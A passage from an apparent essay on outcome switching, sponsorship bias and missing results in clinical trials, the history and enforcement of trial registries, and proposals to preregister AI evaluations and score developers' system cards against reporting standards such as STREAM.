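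Of the 82 trials whose protocol or article named a primary outcome, 51 (62%) had primary outcomes that differed between the two documents. Articles demoted the original primary outcome in 26 trials and omitted it in 20. In 12 trials they promoted a lesser outcome to primary, and in 11 they introduced a primary outcome that the protocol had never mentioned. Some trials had more than one of these changes, and no article mentioned them.

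The changes didn't consistently improve the results. They favoured a significant primary outcome in 16 trials and a non-significant one in 14. Another 11 trials had changes in both directions, and the direction was unclear in the remaining 10. Some protocols were also vague, so an apparent switch might have been an investigator finally deciding which outcome mattered most.

The evidence of bias was stronger when Chan and colleagues looked at every outcome, not just the primary ones. They counted an outcome as fully reported if the articles gave enough data for researchers to combine it with results from other trials. For measures of benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high if the result was significant. This would be true if, for example, articles fully reported 71% of significant results but only 50% of the others. For measures of harm, the odds were 4.7 times as high,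 though that figure comes from only 18 trials.

Chan and colleagues also asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said they had not, and all 42 were wrong. Some may have forgotten the details of a trial they had planned eight years earlier. Lack of statistical significance, space and clinical importance were among the most common reasons given for omissions. Asking an AI company's staff what was left out of a system card would probably reveal little, even if they answered honestly.

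Later researchers could use public registries instead of confidential files. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Only 147 had been adequately registered, with a clear primary outcome on record before the trial ended. In 46 of those 147 (31%), the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the registry. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* that the direction of the change was clear in only 23 of the 46 cases, and that 19 of those 23 favoured a significant result. If changes were equally likely to go either way, at least 19 of 23 would favour significance less than one time in 700.

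The 31% figure was typical. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 comparisons of this kind and found a median discrepancy rate of 31%. The rates varied widely, partly because researchers disagreed about what counts as a change. In November 2026, Prieto and colleagues still put the figure at about one-third, but warned that a discrepancy doesn't prove bias. An investigator may have a good reason to change an outcome, such as a measuring device that stops working.

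Even a small change in definition can decide whether a treatment seems to work. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". The treatment cut the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition (p < 0.001) and by 6% under another (p = 0.89). A drug company that had tried all eight could have published only the most favorable result, and a reader without the protocol would not have known. METR's two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also came from a choice of definition, but METR published both.

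### Better results for the sponsor's drug

On average, trials favour a drug more often when its manufacturer pays for them, as we would expect if commercial interest causes the bias. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review of 75 papers on this question for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In it, industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report a favourable result for the treatment and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the independent trials reported favourable results, for instance, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

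The conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks on a trial's quality, such as whether it assigned patients to treatments properly, couldn't explain the sponsors' advantage. A sponsor can run a trial well and still choose a question whose answer is likely to favour its drug.

The pattern also appears in the most cited trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those with both industry and other funding.

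One weakness of these comparisons is that companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, while governments and universities test less promising ones. Companies may also choose weak drugs to compare theirs against. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that both happen, so it compared trials of exactly the same drugs under different sponsors.

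Her simplest example involves two antidepressants, Wyeth's Effexor and Eli Lilly's Prozac. Wyeth alone paid for 14 trials that compared the two, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. All 17 trials assigned patients at random, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug.

Placebo-controlled trials show the same pattern. In paroxetine trials that involved the drug's maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The drug's apparent benefit was therefore 14 points larger in trials that involved its maker.

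Oostrom combined 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in one statistical model:

efficacy = α + β × Sponsor + γ × X + G + ε

"Efficacy" is how well a drug did compared with the placebo or, if there was no placebo, with the least effective drug in the comparison. Sponsor is 1 if the drug's own maker was involved and 0 if it wasn't. X covers the year of publication and the scale doctors used to rate patients, and ε is everything the model doesn't explain. The important term is G, which gives each drug a separate baseline against each rival, so the model compares a trial of Effexor against Prozac only with other trials of the same two drugs. β measures the difference that sponsorship makes.

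The estimate of β was 0.17 standard deviations, about half of the average efficacy of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in their trial. The effect was larger when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, as expected if each company's funding shifts results towards its own drug.

Oostrom then looked for the cause. She estimated that differences in trial design, such as dose, length, and patients' age, sex and severity, explained 4% of the effect, although the data were compatible with anything up to 45%. Sponsors can still design individual trials to suit their drugs. After an independent review found that the herb St John's wort helped people with mild to moderately severe depression, Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, ran a trial and reported that the herb didn't work for major depression. Critics complained that Pfizer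 had tested it on seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's advocates didn't expect it to help.

Missing trials seemed to explain most of the sponsorship effect. Trials with a good result for the sponsor's drug were much more likely to reach a journal, and this link was weaker when the drug's maker wasn't involved. Adding the 77 unpublished trials she could find cut the effect by 20%. There were surely more, since she had results for only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials that investigators registered between 2006 and 2010. When she assumed that three trials were missing for every one in her sample, and that the missing ones resembled the unpublished trials she had found, the effect shrank by about 90%. She calls this a rough calculation, and it depends heavily on those assumptions. The effect was also smaller after journals began to require registration in 2005.

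Oostrom's comparison is the best evidence that a financial stake changes what gets published. But that stake is in selling a drug, and a company would have it even if its founder owned every share. The effect was larger for drugs that doctors went on to prescribe more often. Companies may have tried harder when more money was at stake, or flattering trials may have helped to sell the drugs, and either could happen without pressure from investors.

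### Less outcome switching in company trials

Studies have found no clear evidence that outcome switching is more common in industry-funded trials. Nine of the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed compared trials with and without industry funding. Eight found no significant difference in how often the primary outcome changed, and one found fewer changes in industry trials. Chan and colleagues found no significant link between funding and the size of the reporting bias. Industry had fully funded 61% of the trials with a changed primary outcome and 49% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials in the risk of selective outcome reporting.

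*Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) found less switching in company-funded trials. It covered 216 trials of cancer drugs from 2015 whose main measure was a stand-in for survival, such as how long patients went without their tumours growing. The main measure had changed in 39 trials (18%), though half of these changes were minor. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of a change in company-funded trials were about a fifth of those in trials funded by non-profits.

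That figure probably exaggerates the difference, though company-funded trials may still switch outcomes less often. The two researchers report an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.27, but their counts produce it only if the non-profit group also includes 14 trials with unknown funding, half of which had switched. Without those 14, the rates are 10% for company-funded trials (11 of 112) and 22% for non-profit ones (9 of 41). This gives an odds ratio of about 0.39, which is only borderline statistically significant.

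Companies may switch outcomes less often because they hire professionals to run their trials and regulators check their protocols. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado point out that companies may also have less need to switch if they can leave a failed trial unpublished. Suppose a company and a university each run 100 trials, and half of each set fail. The university publishes all 100 but switches the outcome in 20 of the failures to make them look positive. The company publishes its 50 successes and five failures with switched outcomes, but doesn't publish the other 45 failures.

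| | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Trials run | 100 | 100 |
| Articles | 55 | 100 |
| Articles with a switched outcome | 5 (9%) | 20 (20%) |
| Articles that look positive | 55 (100%) | 70 (70%) |

The company switches outcomes less than half as often, yet its published record is far more misleading. Ranking AI developers by how often they changed a pass mark in their system cards could mislead in the same way, because a developer that dropped whole tests might rank best.

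### InterMune's press release

InterMune, a small listed company in California, had a drug called Actimmune that the FDA had approved for two rare diseases. InterMune wanted to show that the drug also helped people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs that had no approved treatment. Doctors could already prescribe it for that disease, at about $50,000 per patient per year.

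InterMune tested Actimmune on 330 patients. The primary outcome was how long they lived without the disease getting worse, and Actimmune failed to improve it significantly. BioCentury's *Actimmune misses hurdle, but gains gold* (2002) reports that the disease progressed in 46.3% of patients on Actimmune and 51.8% of those on the placebo, with a p-value of 0.5, which means a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the drug had no effect.

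InterMune then looked more closely at deaths. Of the 162 patients on Actimmune, 16 had died, compared with 28 of 168 on the placebo. The difference was encouraging but not quite significant (p = 0.08). The company then divided the patients by how badly the disease had damaged their lungs. Among those with mild to moderate disease, 6 of 126 had died on the drug and 21 of 128 on the placebo, a reduction of about 70% with a p-value of 0.004. By subtraction, 10 of the 36 sicker patients on Actimmune had died, compared with 7 of 40 on the placebo. If the drug reduced deaths in the first group, it may have increased them in the second, though these numbers are too small to tell.

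A p-value of 0.004 is much weaker evidence when a company finds the subgroup after seeing the data. If the drug does nothing and the company tests 20 independent subgroups, the chance that at least one produces a p-value that low is 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 8%. The result was a good reason to run another trial, but it didn't show that the drug worked.

On 28 August 2002 InterMune issued a press release headlined "Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF" (idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis), with a 70% reduction in deaths reported in the subheading. The company acknowledged in the text that the drug had missed its primary outcome, but didn't disclose that it had chosen the subgroup behind the 70% figure after seeing the data. Within a week BioCentury wrote that Actimmune "increased patient survival time" and that survival might be a more relevant measure than the primary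 outcome.

The drug looked less impressive after a further three to five months of follow-up. BioWorld, another trade publication, reported p-values for survival of 0.45 and 0.61 in two overlapping groups of patients with poor lung capacity.

InterMune then started a larger trial with survival as the primary outcome, on the grounds that it hadn't followed the first patients for long enough, according to BioWorld. In March 2007 it announced that it was stopping this trial on the advice of an independent committee (InterMune, 2007). The trial had not shown the survival benefit claimed in the headline. FDAnews' *InterMune discontinues study of Actimmune for IPF* reports that, of the 826 patients, 14.5% of those on Actimmune had died, compared with 12.7% of those on the placebo.

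In 2009 a jury convicted W. Scott Harkonen, InterMune's former chief executive, of wire fraud over the press release but acquitted him of a separate charge about the drug's labelling. He argued that all the numbers in the release were correct and that he had only interpreted them, and some prominent statisticians supported him. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

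InterMune's conduct is unusually well documented, but the record doesn't show that the company acted because of investors. A listed company's press release reaches shareholders, doctors and patients at the same time, and prosecutors focused on InterMune's wish to sell more Actimmune. A private company with a drug to sell would have found the headline just as useful. Even a jump in the share price wouldn't show which motive was behind it, because higher sales also benefit shareholders.

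### Merck and Vioxx

InterMune exaggerated a benefit, whereas Merck played down a danger. In 2000 a journal article about Merck's painkiller Vioxx reported 17 heart attacks among patients on the drug and 4 in a similar-sized group on naproxen, an older painkiller. It left out three more heart attacks among Vioxx patients that at least two of its authors had known about months before publication. Merck said these had happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart problems. But that date was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems, where Vioxx did better than naproxen.

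Adding the three missing cases raises the ratio from about four to one to five to one, so readers could see a warning sign without them. Merck's explanation of the figures probably misled people more, because it suggested that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx was therefore harmless. ProMarket says more bluntly that Merck hid the risk of strokes and heart attacks.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another of its trials found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on the drug as on a placebo. Its shares fell 27% that day, reducing its market value by about $27 billion. The company later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits and $830 million to settle one by investors. Shareholders as a group would have been better off if Merck had taken the danger seriously in 2000. But Vioxx brought in billions of dollars a year in the meantime, and anyone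 who sold their shares before the withdrawal avoided the loss.

### Share prices before trial results

If news of a trial leaks, or investors are good at guessing how it will turn out, share prices should move before the company announces anything. Rothenstein, Tomlinson and colleagues (2011) studied 59 late-stage trials of cancer drugs. In the 120 trading days before the announcement, the shares of companies with good results rose by 13.7% on average, while those of companies with bad results fell by 0.7%. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Overgaard and colleagues (2000) had found a similar pattern among biotechnology companies.

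People with inside knowledge may have traded on it or passed it on. Outside investors may also have worked out from earlier trials which drugs were promising, which is legal. Either way, these studies show only that share prices can anticipate results, not that a company with a rising share price reports its trials any differently.

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) came closer to separating companies by their need for investors. They collected the p-values for primary outcomes that sponsors had reported to the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. If investigators often nudged failed results into statistical significance, p-values would cluster just under 5%. They found no such cluster overall. Oostrom found weak signs of one in the published trials she studied, whether or not the drug's maker was involved.

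The researchers did find that a larger share of results was significant in phase III, the large trials that companies run before seeking approval, than in the smaller phase II trials that precede them. Much of this increase can occur without misreporting, because companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II. This selection could explain almost all of the increase for large companies, but only part of it for small ones. The frequency of small companies' phase III results also jumped at the 5% significance threshold, as it would if some results just short of significance had gone missing or been changed.

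A small drug company often has one main product and little revenue, so a failed phase III trial can cut off its funding. A large company can absorb the failure and fund the next trial from its sales. The difference between them is what one would expect if dependence on investors distorted results. But small companies also have less reputation to protect, and they may be better or worse than large ones at choosing which drugs to take forward, in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

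## What trial registries changed and what they missed

A drug company can mislead doctors by leaving a failed trial unpublished or changing the measure it reports. Journals and governments have tried three safeguards against this. They serve different purposes, although people often call all three "registration".

Under trial registration, the sponsor enters a trial and its primary outcome in a public registry before enrolling patients. Under results reporting, the sponsor must also post the results there by a deadline, whether or not a journal publishes them. Under regulatory review, a regulator receives the data from every trial of a drug and checks the sponsor's analysis.

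| Safeguard | Unpublished trials | Switched outcomes | Flattering analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before the start | Shows that the trial exists, but not its result | Shows the switch, if the entry is precise | Little help |
| Compulsory posting of results | Shows the result, if someone registered the trial | Shows the result for the original outcome | Little help, since the sponsor does the analysis |
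| Regulator with complete data | Shows the result to the regulator | Shows the switch to the regulator | The regulator can redo the analysis |

Suppose a company runs four trials of a pill and only one succeeds. If the company only has to register its trials, a doctor can find four registry entries and one published article, and may guess that the other three trials went badly. If it must also post the results, the doctor can read about the three failures. If only the regulator sees the data, the regulator can refuse to approve the pill, but a doctor who reads journals still sees only the successful trial.

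*Effectiveness of antidepressants* points out that sponsors of the older antidepressants had less room to distort results in the FDA's files than in journals. The FDA therefore knew about failures that doctors never saw.

### From a lawsuit to a federal law

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but many companies registered few of their trials. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant Paxil. He alleged that the company had run at least five trials in children and teenagers and published only one, whose results were mixed. In 1998 staff at one of GlaxoSmithKline's predecessors had written that they should manage the release of the data to "minimise any potential negative commercial impact". Researchers rarely get such direct evidence of a motive, though the staff may have been thinking more about sales than about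 shareholders.

GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online. According to the lawsuit, prescriptions for children's mood disorders had brought in about $55 million in 2002, so the promise to post results probably mattered more than the payment.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of the Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that their journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. From July 2005, investigators had to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. The editors had no legal powers, but investigators badly wanted to publish in their journals. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73%, from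 13,153 to 22,714.

In 2007, Congress required sponsors to register most trials of drugs and medical devices and to post results, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. A federal rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the results requirement to products the FDA had never approved, and required sponsors to post the trial's protocol and its plan for analysing the data. The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for missing results, according to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

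The law doesn't cover phase I trials, the small early studies that mainly test whether a drug is safe. It also lets a company seeking approval for a drug apply for more time to post trial results. During that time, investors are guessing whether the FDA will approve the drug, and a press release like InterMune's may be the only public account of the trial.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

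Striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. A drop this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0005).

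Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin argue that investigators could once measure many things and present the most successful as the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the investigators had been able to present those measures as their main results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked positive, almost the same share as before 2000.

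Other things also changed around 2000, and because registration and date coincide exactly, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out some other explanations. The later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Companies hadn't withdrawn either; they contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials.

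The type of primary outcome also changed across Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials. About 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a bodily measurement, such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can often change without saving lives. Only about four of the later trials did. But even among trials that counted events such as heart attacks, strokes or deaths, the share showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

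A change in the treatments is harder to dismiss. At least eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fats, which had looked promising in weaker studies but may not work. Patients in later trials also got better ordinary care, so a new drug had less room to improve on it. Large trials often fail anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials from across medicine and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

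The dates also weaken the case that registration caused the fall from 57% to 8%. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, and the registry didn't exist yet, so investigators must have registered many of them partway through. Late registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it isn't the same as registering before the trial starts. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but nobody can say how much.

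### Newer antidepressants

In 2022, Turner and colleagues examined whether the reporting of antidepressant trials had improved. They repeated their earlier analysis for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, then compared the results with those for the 12 older drugs.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials without a positive result that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
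| Average effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 (32%) | 0.05 (21%) |

Reporting clearly improved, but journals still reported fewer than half of the negative trials accurately. Registration is only one possible reason for the improvement. The typical newer trial had about 440 patients, three times as many as the typical older one, and a company may find it harder to hide a trial that involved so many doctors and patients. Four drugs are also a small sample, so one company's behaviour can change the average a lot.

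Of the 15 negative trials on the list, eight had a registry number, and journals reported six of those accurately. Journals accurately reported only one of the seven without a number. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time if the trials were independent, but they weren't. Five of the seven unregistered trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and none of those five reached a journal. They may also have been older, from a time when companies expected less scrutiny.

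The two registered trials with reporting problems both tested desvenlafaxine, and the company pooled their results in a single article. Both had public registry entries, so a careful reader could have discovered that the article combined two separate trials, but registration did not ensure that anyone would check.

### Late and vague entries

An investigator who registers a trial after seeing the results can enter whichever outcome worked, and a reader who checks the entry against the article will find no discrepancy. Such late entries probably lowered the median rate of changed primary outcomes in the review by Jones and colleagues, which was 31% overall but 41% among studies that used only outcomes registered in advance.

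Late registration remained common long after the journals' rule. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) examined 101 trials published between 2018 and 2021. Investigators had registered 49 of them after the trial began. The primary outcome had changed in 23 trials, and none of the articles mentioned the change. The researchers could judge the direction of the change in 16 cases, and only six favoured a significant result.

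*Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) found much the same in 251 reports of trials of COVID-19 drugs. Investigators had registered 56% of the trials in advance and 37% late. Some of the late registrations are excusable in an emergency, and most came within 30 days of the start, before many trials would have had results. But 104 reports gave a different primary outcome from the registry, and only 16 of those disclosed the discrepancy. Peer review did little to improve the reporting of the 78 trials that first appeared as preprints and later came out in journals.

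A sponsor can also register a trial on time but write an entry so loose that almost any result fits it. Suppose the entry for an antidepressant trial gives the primary outcome as "improvement in depression". The sponsor could use either of two common rating scales, measure patients at four, six or eight weeks, and report either the average change or the share of patients who improved by half, which makes 12 possible primary outcomes. If the drug did nothing and each outcome had an independent 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one would show a benefit would be 46%. Real outcomes would be correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

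A precise entry names the scale, the date and the method of calculation. Even published articles often lack this detail. Kapp and colleagues found that only 32% of the COVID-19 reports fully defined the primary outcome. A vague entry also protects the sponsor from critics. Pellat and colleagues did not count a trial as having switched its outcome if the registered version was only less precise than the published one. This rule is fair to honest investigators, but it also lets dishonest ones go undetected.

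### What happened when outsiders checked

In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) at the University of Oxford examined whether leading journals enforced their own standards. They checked every trial published over about six weeks, starting in October 2015, in the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA, the Lancet, the BMJ and the Annals of Internal Medicine. They compared each article with the protocol written before the trial or, if they couldn't get one, with the registry entry. When they found undeclared changes, they wrote to the journal asking for a correction.

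Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. On average, each article correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes without saying that they were new. The 87% is much higher than the 31% in the review by Jones and colleagues because it includes secondary outcomes, and a missing secondary outcome is often a minor fault. Still, these journals had all endorsed guidelines under which investigators should declare such changes.

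The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, typically after about three months. The New England Journal and JAMA published none. Editors at the New England Journal replied that interested readers could compare the article with the protocol and registry themselves. Few readers have time to do this, and an editor who already has the documents could do it once for everyone.

The Annals published the letters but advised readers not to treat COMPare's findings as a measure of a trial's quality. Its editors argued that an outcome chosen in advance can turn out to be a poor one, and that judging a change takes expertise. They had a point, since a rule against all changes would force investigators to keep bad measures. But COMPare had asked only for articles to disclose the changes, and an investigator with a good reason to drop an outcome can explain it in a sentence.

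The editors were reluctant to publish corrections even though they weren't selling a drug and some of them had helped create the registration rule. A body with no stake in a product may therefore not police it well. Journals have their own reason to avoid corrections, since publishing one is more embarrassing than ignoring a letter.

### Missing results and missing fines

The duty to post results is easier to check, because it only requires looking at whether a summary was in the registry by the deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due between January 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and for 41% they had done so on time. The odds of meeting the deadline were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors that ran many trials did far better than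 those that ran few.

This is the opposite of what a simple theory of financial pressure predicts, because a company has more to lose from a bad result than a university does. Large companies have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines and need to stay on good terms with the FDA. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for open trial results, suggests that when academics fail to report, it is mostly because unsuccessful trials do little for their careers.

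The FDA (2026) announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results in the registry. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker that puts the share at 21.5%. The figures differ partly because the law is so complicated that the FDA has to study each trial's file to decide whether the law applies. Both are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found missing, partly because some trials have had more time to report late. The trials in their study were at most 20 months overdue, while some of those in the 2026 figures have had eight years.

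The FDA had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" and said they had a duty to publish results regardless of the effect on their share price. He offered no evidence that share prices were the reason for the missing results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, blame most failures to report on missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. They are lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, so they see many ordinary mistakes but also have clients to defend. A registry can't show which explanation is right, because an entry without results looks the same whether the sponsor forgot to report them or hid them.

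The FDA rarely goes beyond a reminder. It first sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to check its records, and Wicks and Clissold counted 232 of these between 2013 and April 2026. It can then send a formal notice of noncompliance, and it may impose a fine if the sponsor hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days.

In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices and no fines. Five notices went to companies, two to individual doctors and one to a foundation. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October. The FDA had still not imposed any fines 19 years after Congress allowed it to, according to TranspariMED's page, updated in November 2026.

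The first formal notice over missing trial results went to Acceleron Pharma, a listed company, in April 2021. The notice evidently didn't deter Merck, which agreed five months later to buy Acceleron for about $11.5 billion. The trial tested a kidney cancer drug that Acceleron had already abandoned, so the missing results probably meant little to investors.

In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned the FDA to send more notices, impose fines and publish its pre-notices. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. The agency has limited staff, and it told the magazine Undark that automated emails use fewer resources than reviewing cases one by one.

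TranspariMED, which had suggested the mass reminders, expects them to bring in hundreds of missing results and says similar reminders worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor who helped lead the petition, worried that the reminders would be "more symbolic than substantive". Nobody has yet published how many recipients responded.

### A gatekeeper, an audit and a penalty

Registration has worked best when sponsors needed something from whoever asked for it. Investigators could register trials from 2000, but they registered thousands of them only when the journals threatened not to publish unregistered trials. The FDA has even more power over a company that wants to sell a drug. It sometimes approves a drug on condition that the company runs further studies, and companies completed these for nearly nine in ten such drugs, according to RAPS's *Study* (2026), a news report from a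 society of regulatory professionals. Most of the results also became public. A company has much more reason to satisfy the FDA when its drug is on the market than when it has abandoned the drug.

If a journal or regulator asks only for a registration number, researchers can meet the requirement with a late or vague entry. Somebody also has to compare the entry with the final report. FDA reviewers do this when they assess a drug, and they caught the switched outcomes in the antidepressant trials. Most journals left this check to readers, and COMPare found undeclared changes in nearly nine in ten articles. The comparison requires a dated entry that names the exact measure, a record of any later edits, and access to the protocol, which Kapp and colleagues could find for only 38% of the COVID-19 trials.

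The likelihood of a penalty matters more than its size. A sponsor that withholds results for a year could in theory owe the FDA about $3.65 million. But the FDA has issued eight formal notices, fewer than one for every 375 trials on its 2026 reminder list. Even if every notice had led to the full $3.65 million, the fines would have averaged less than $10,000 per trial on the list, which is trivial beside the sales of a successful drug. Journal editors threatened only to reject articles, but in 2005 investigators believed the editors would do it.

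## Registering AI evaluations before they are run

An AI developer can start an evaluation without telling anybody, whereas a drug company has to show its plans to an ethics committee before it can enrol patients. The Evaluation Cards audit found no links to preregistrations for any of its 635 benchmarks. Several groups have proposed what evaluators should write down and when, which would make published results easier to check. But a developer can hide an AI test far more easily than a drug company can hide a trial, so an AI registry would need some protections that drug registries lack.

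### What the proposals would record

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to trial registration. Under its protocol, the evaluator registers a test's goals, its design and a plan for running it before starting. The evaluator can still change the plan, for example by dropping half the questions if they turn out to be faulty, but should document and justify the change.

Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams that have no procedures of their own, though they hope frontier developers and regulators will use it too. They complain that the largest developers' system cards give very little information about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. A preregistered plan would reveal any other tests only if the public could see it from the start. But Carro and colleagues describe evaluators reporting the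 plan together with the results, so a test with unpublished results may have no public plan either.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for what a system card should include about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, companies and non-profits. The standard has 28 items, but about 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as separate questions for tests graded by people and by software. The items cover the exact model version, the elicitation, the number of runs, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

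STREAM is a standard for reports, so a company could meet most of it without preregistering anything. But two items concern decisions a company should make in advance. The report should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It should also state what evidence would prove the company's conclusion wrong, and whether the company preregistered those conditions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance, AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 and described adoption as voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, then built on the draft in *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators.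 Under the guide, evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. If they improve their prompts as they go, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so readers can't use it to determine whether a model passed.

In June 2026, the Evals-Consensus project produced a list of 27 practices using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the practices cover constructing, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and reporting their results. AI Evaluation Digest's February issue described the consultation itself as "functionally a pre-registered protocol".

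| Proposal | Before the test | After the test | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREP-Eval | Preregistered goals, design and plan | Results, with any changes to the plan | Readers, or a client who puts the protocol in a contract |
| STREAM | Nothing compulsory | Details of the test, the elicitation, the scores and the conclusions | Anyone with the scoring guide; an outside body for secret details |
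| NIST's draft and the network's guide | A stated objective | A record of changes to prompts and scoring | Adoption is voluntary |
| Evals-Consensus | Good practice in building tests | Good practice in documenting and reporting them | Adoption is voluntary |

None of these would make anyone responsible for pursuing a company over a missing result. Even the FDA, which has legal powers, does this only half-heartedly.

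### Three system cards scored against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams so the teams could object. The reports were among the most detailed of their time. They came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have written them to fit it.

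Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in full or in part, by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, which include full details of the elicitation and the conditions that would prove the company's conclusion wrong. A reader therefore couldn't check whether a company had set its pass mark before seeing the scores.

The answer format of a test can affect whether a new model appears better than an older one. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions in a format where the model picks a single answer. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, the test's maker, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

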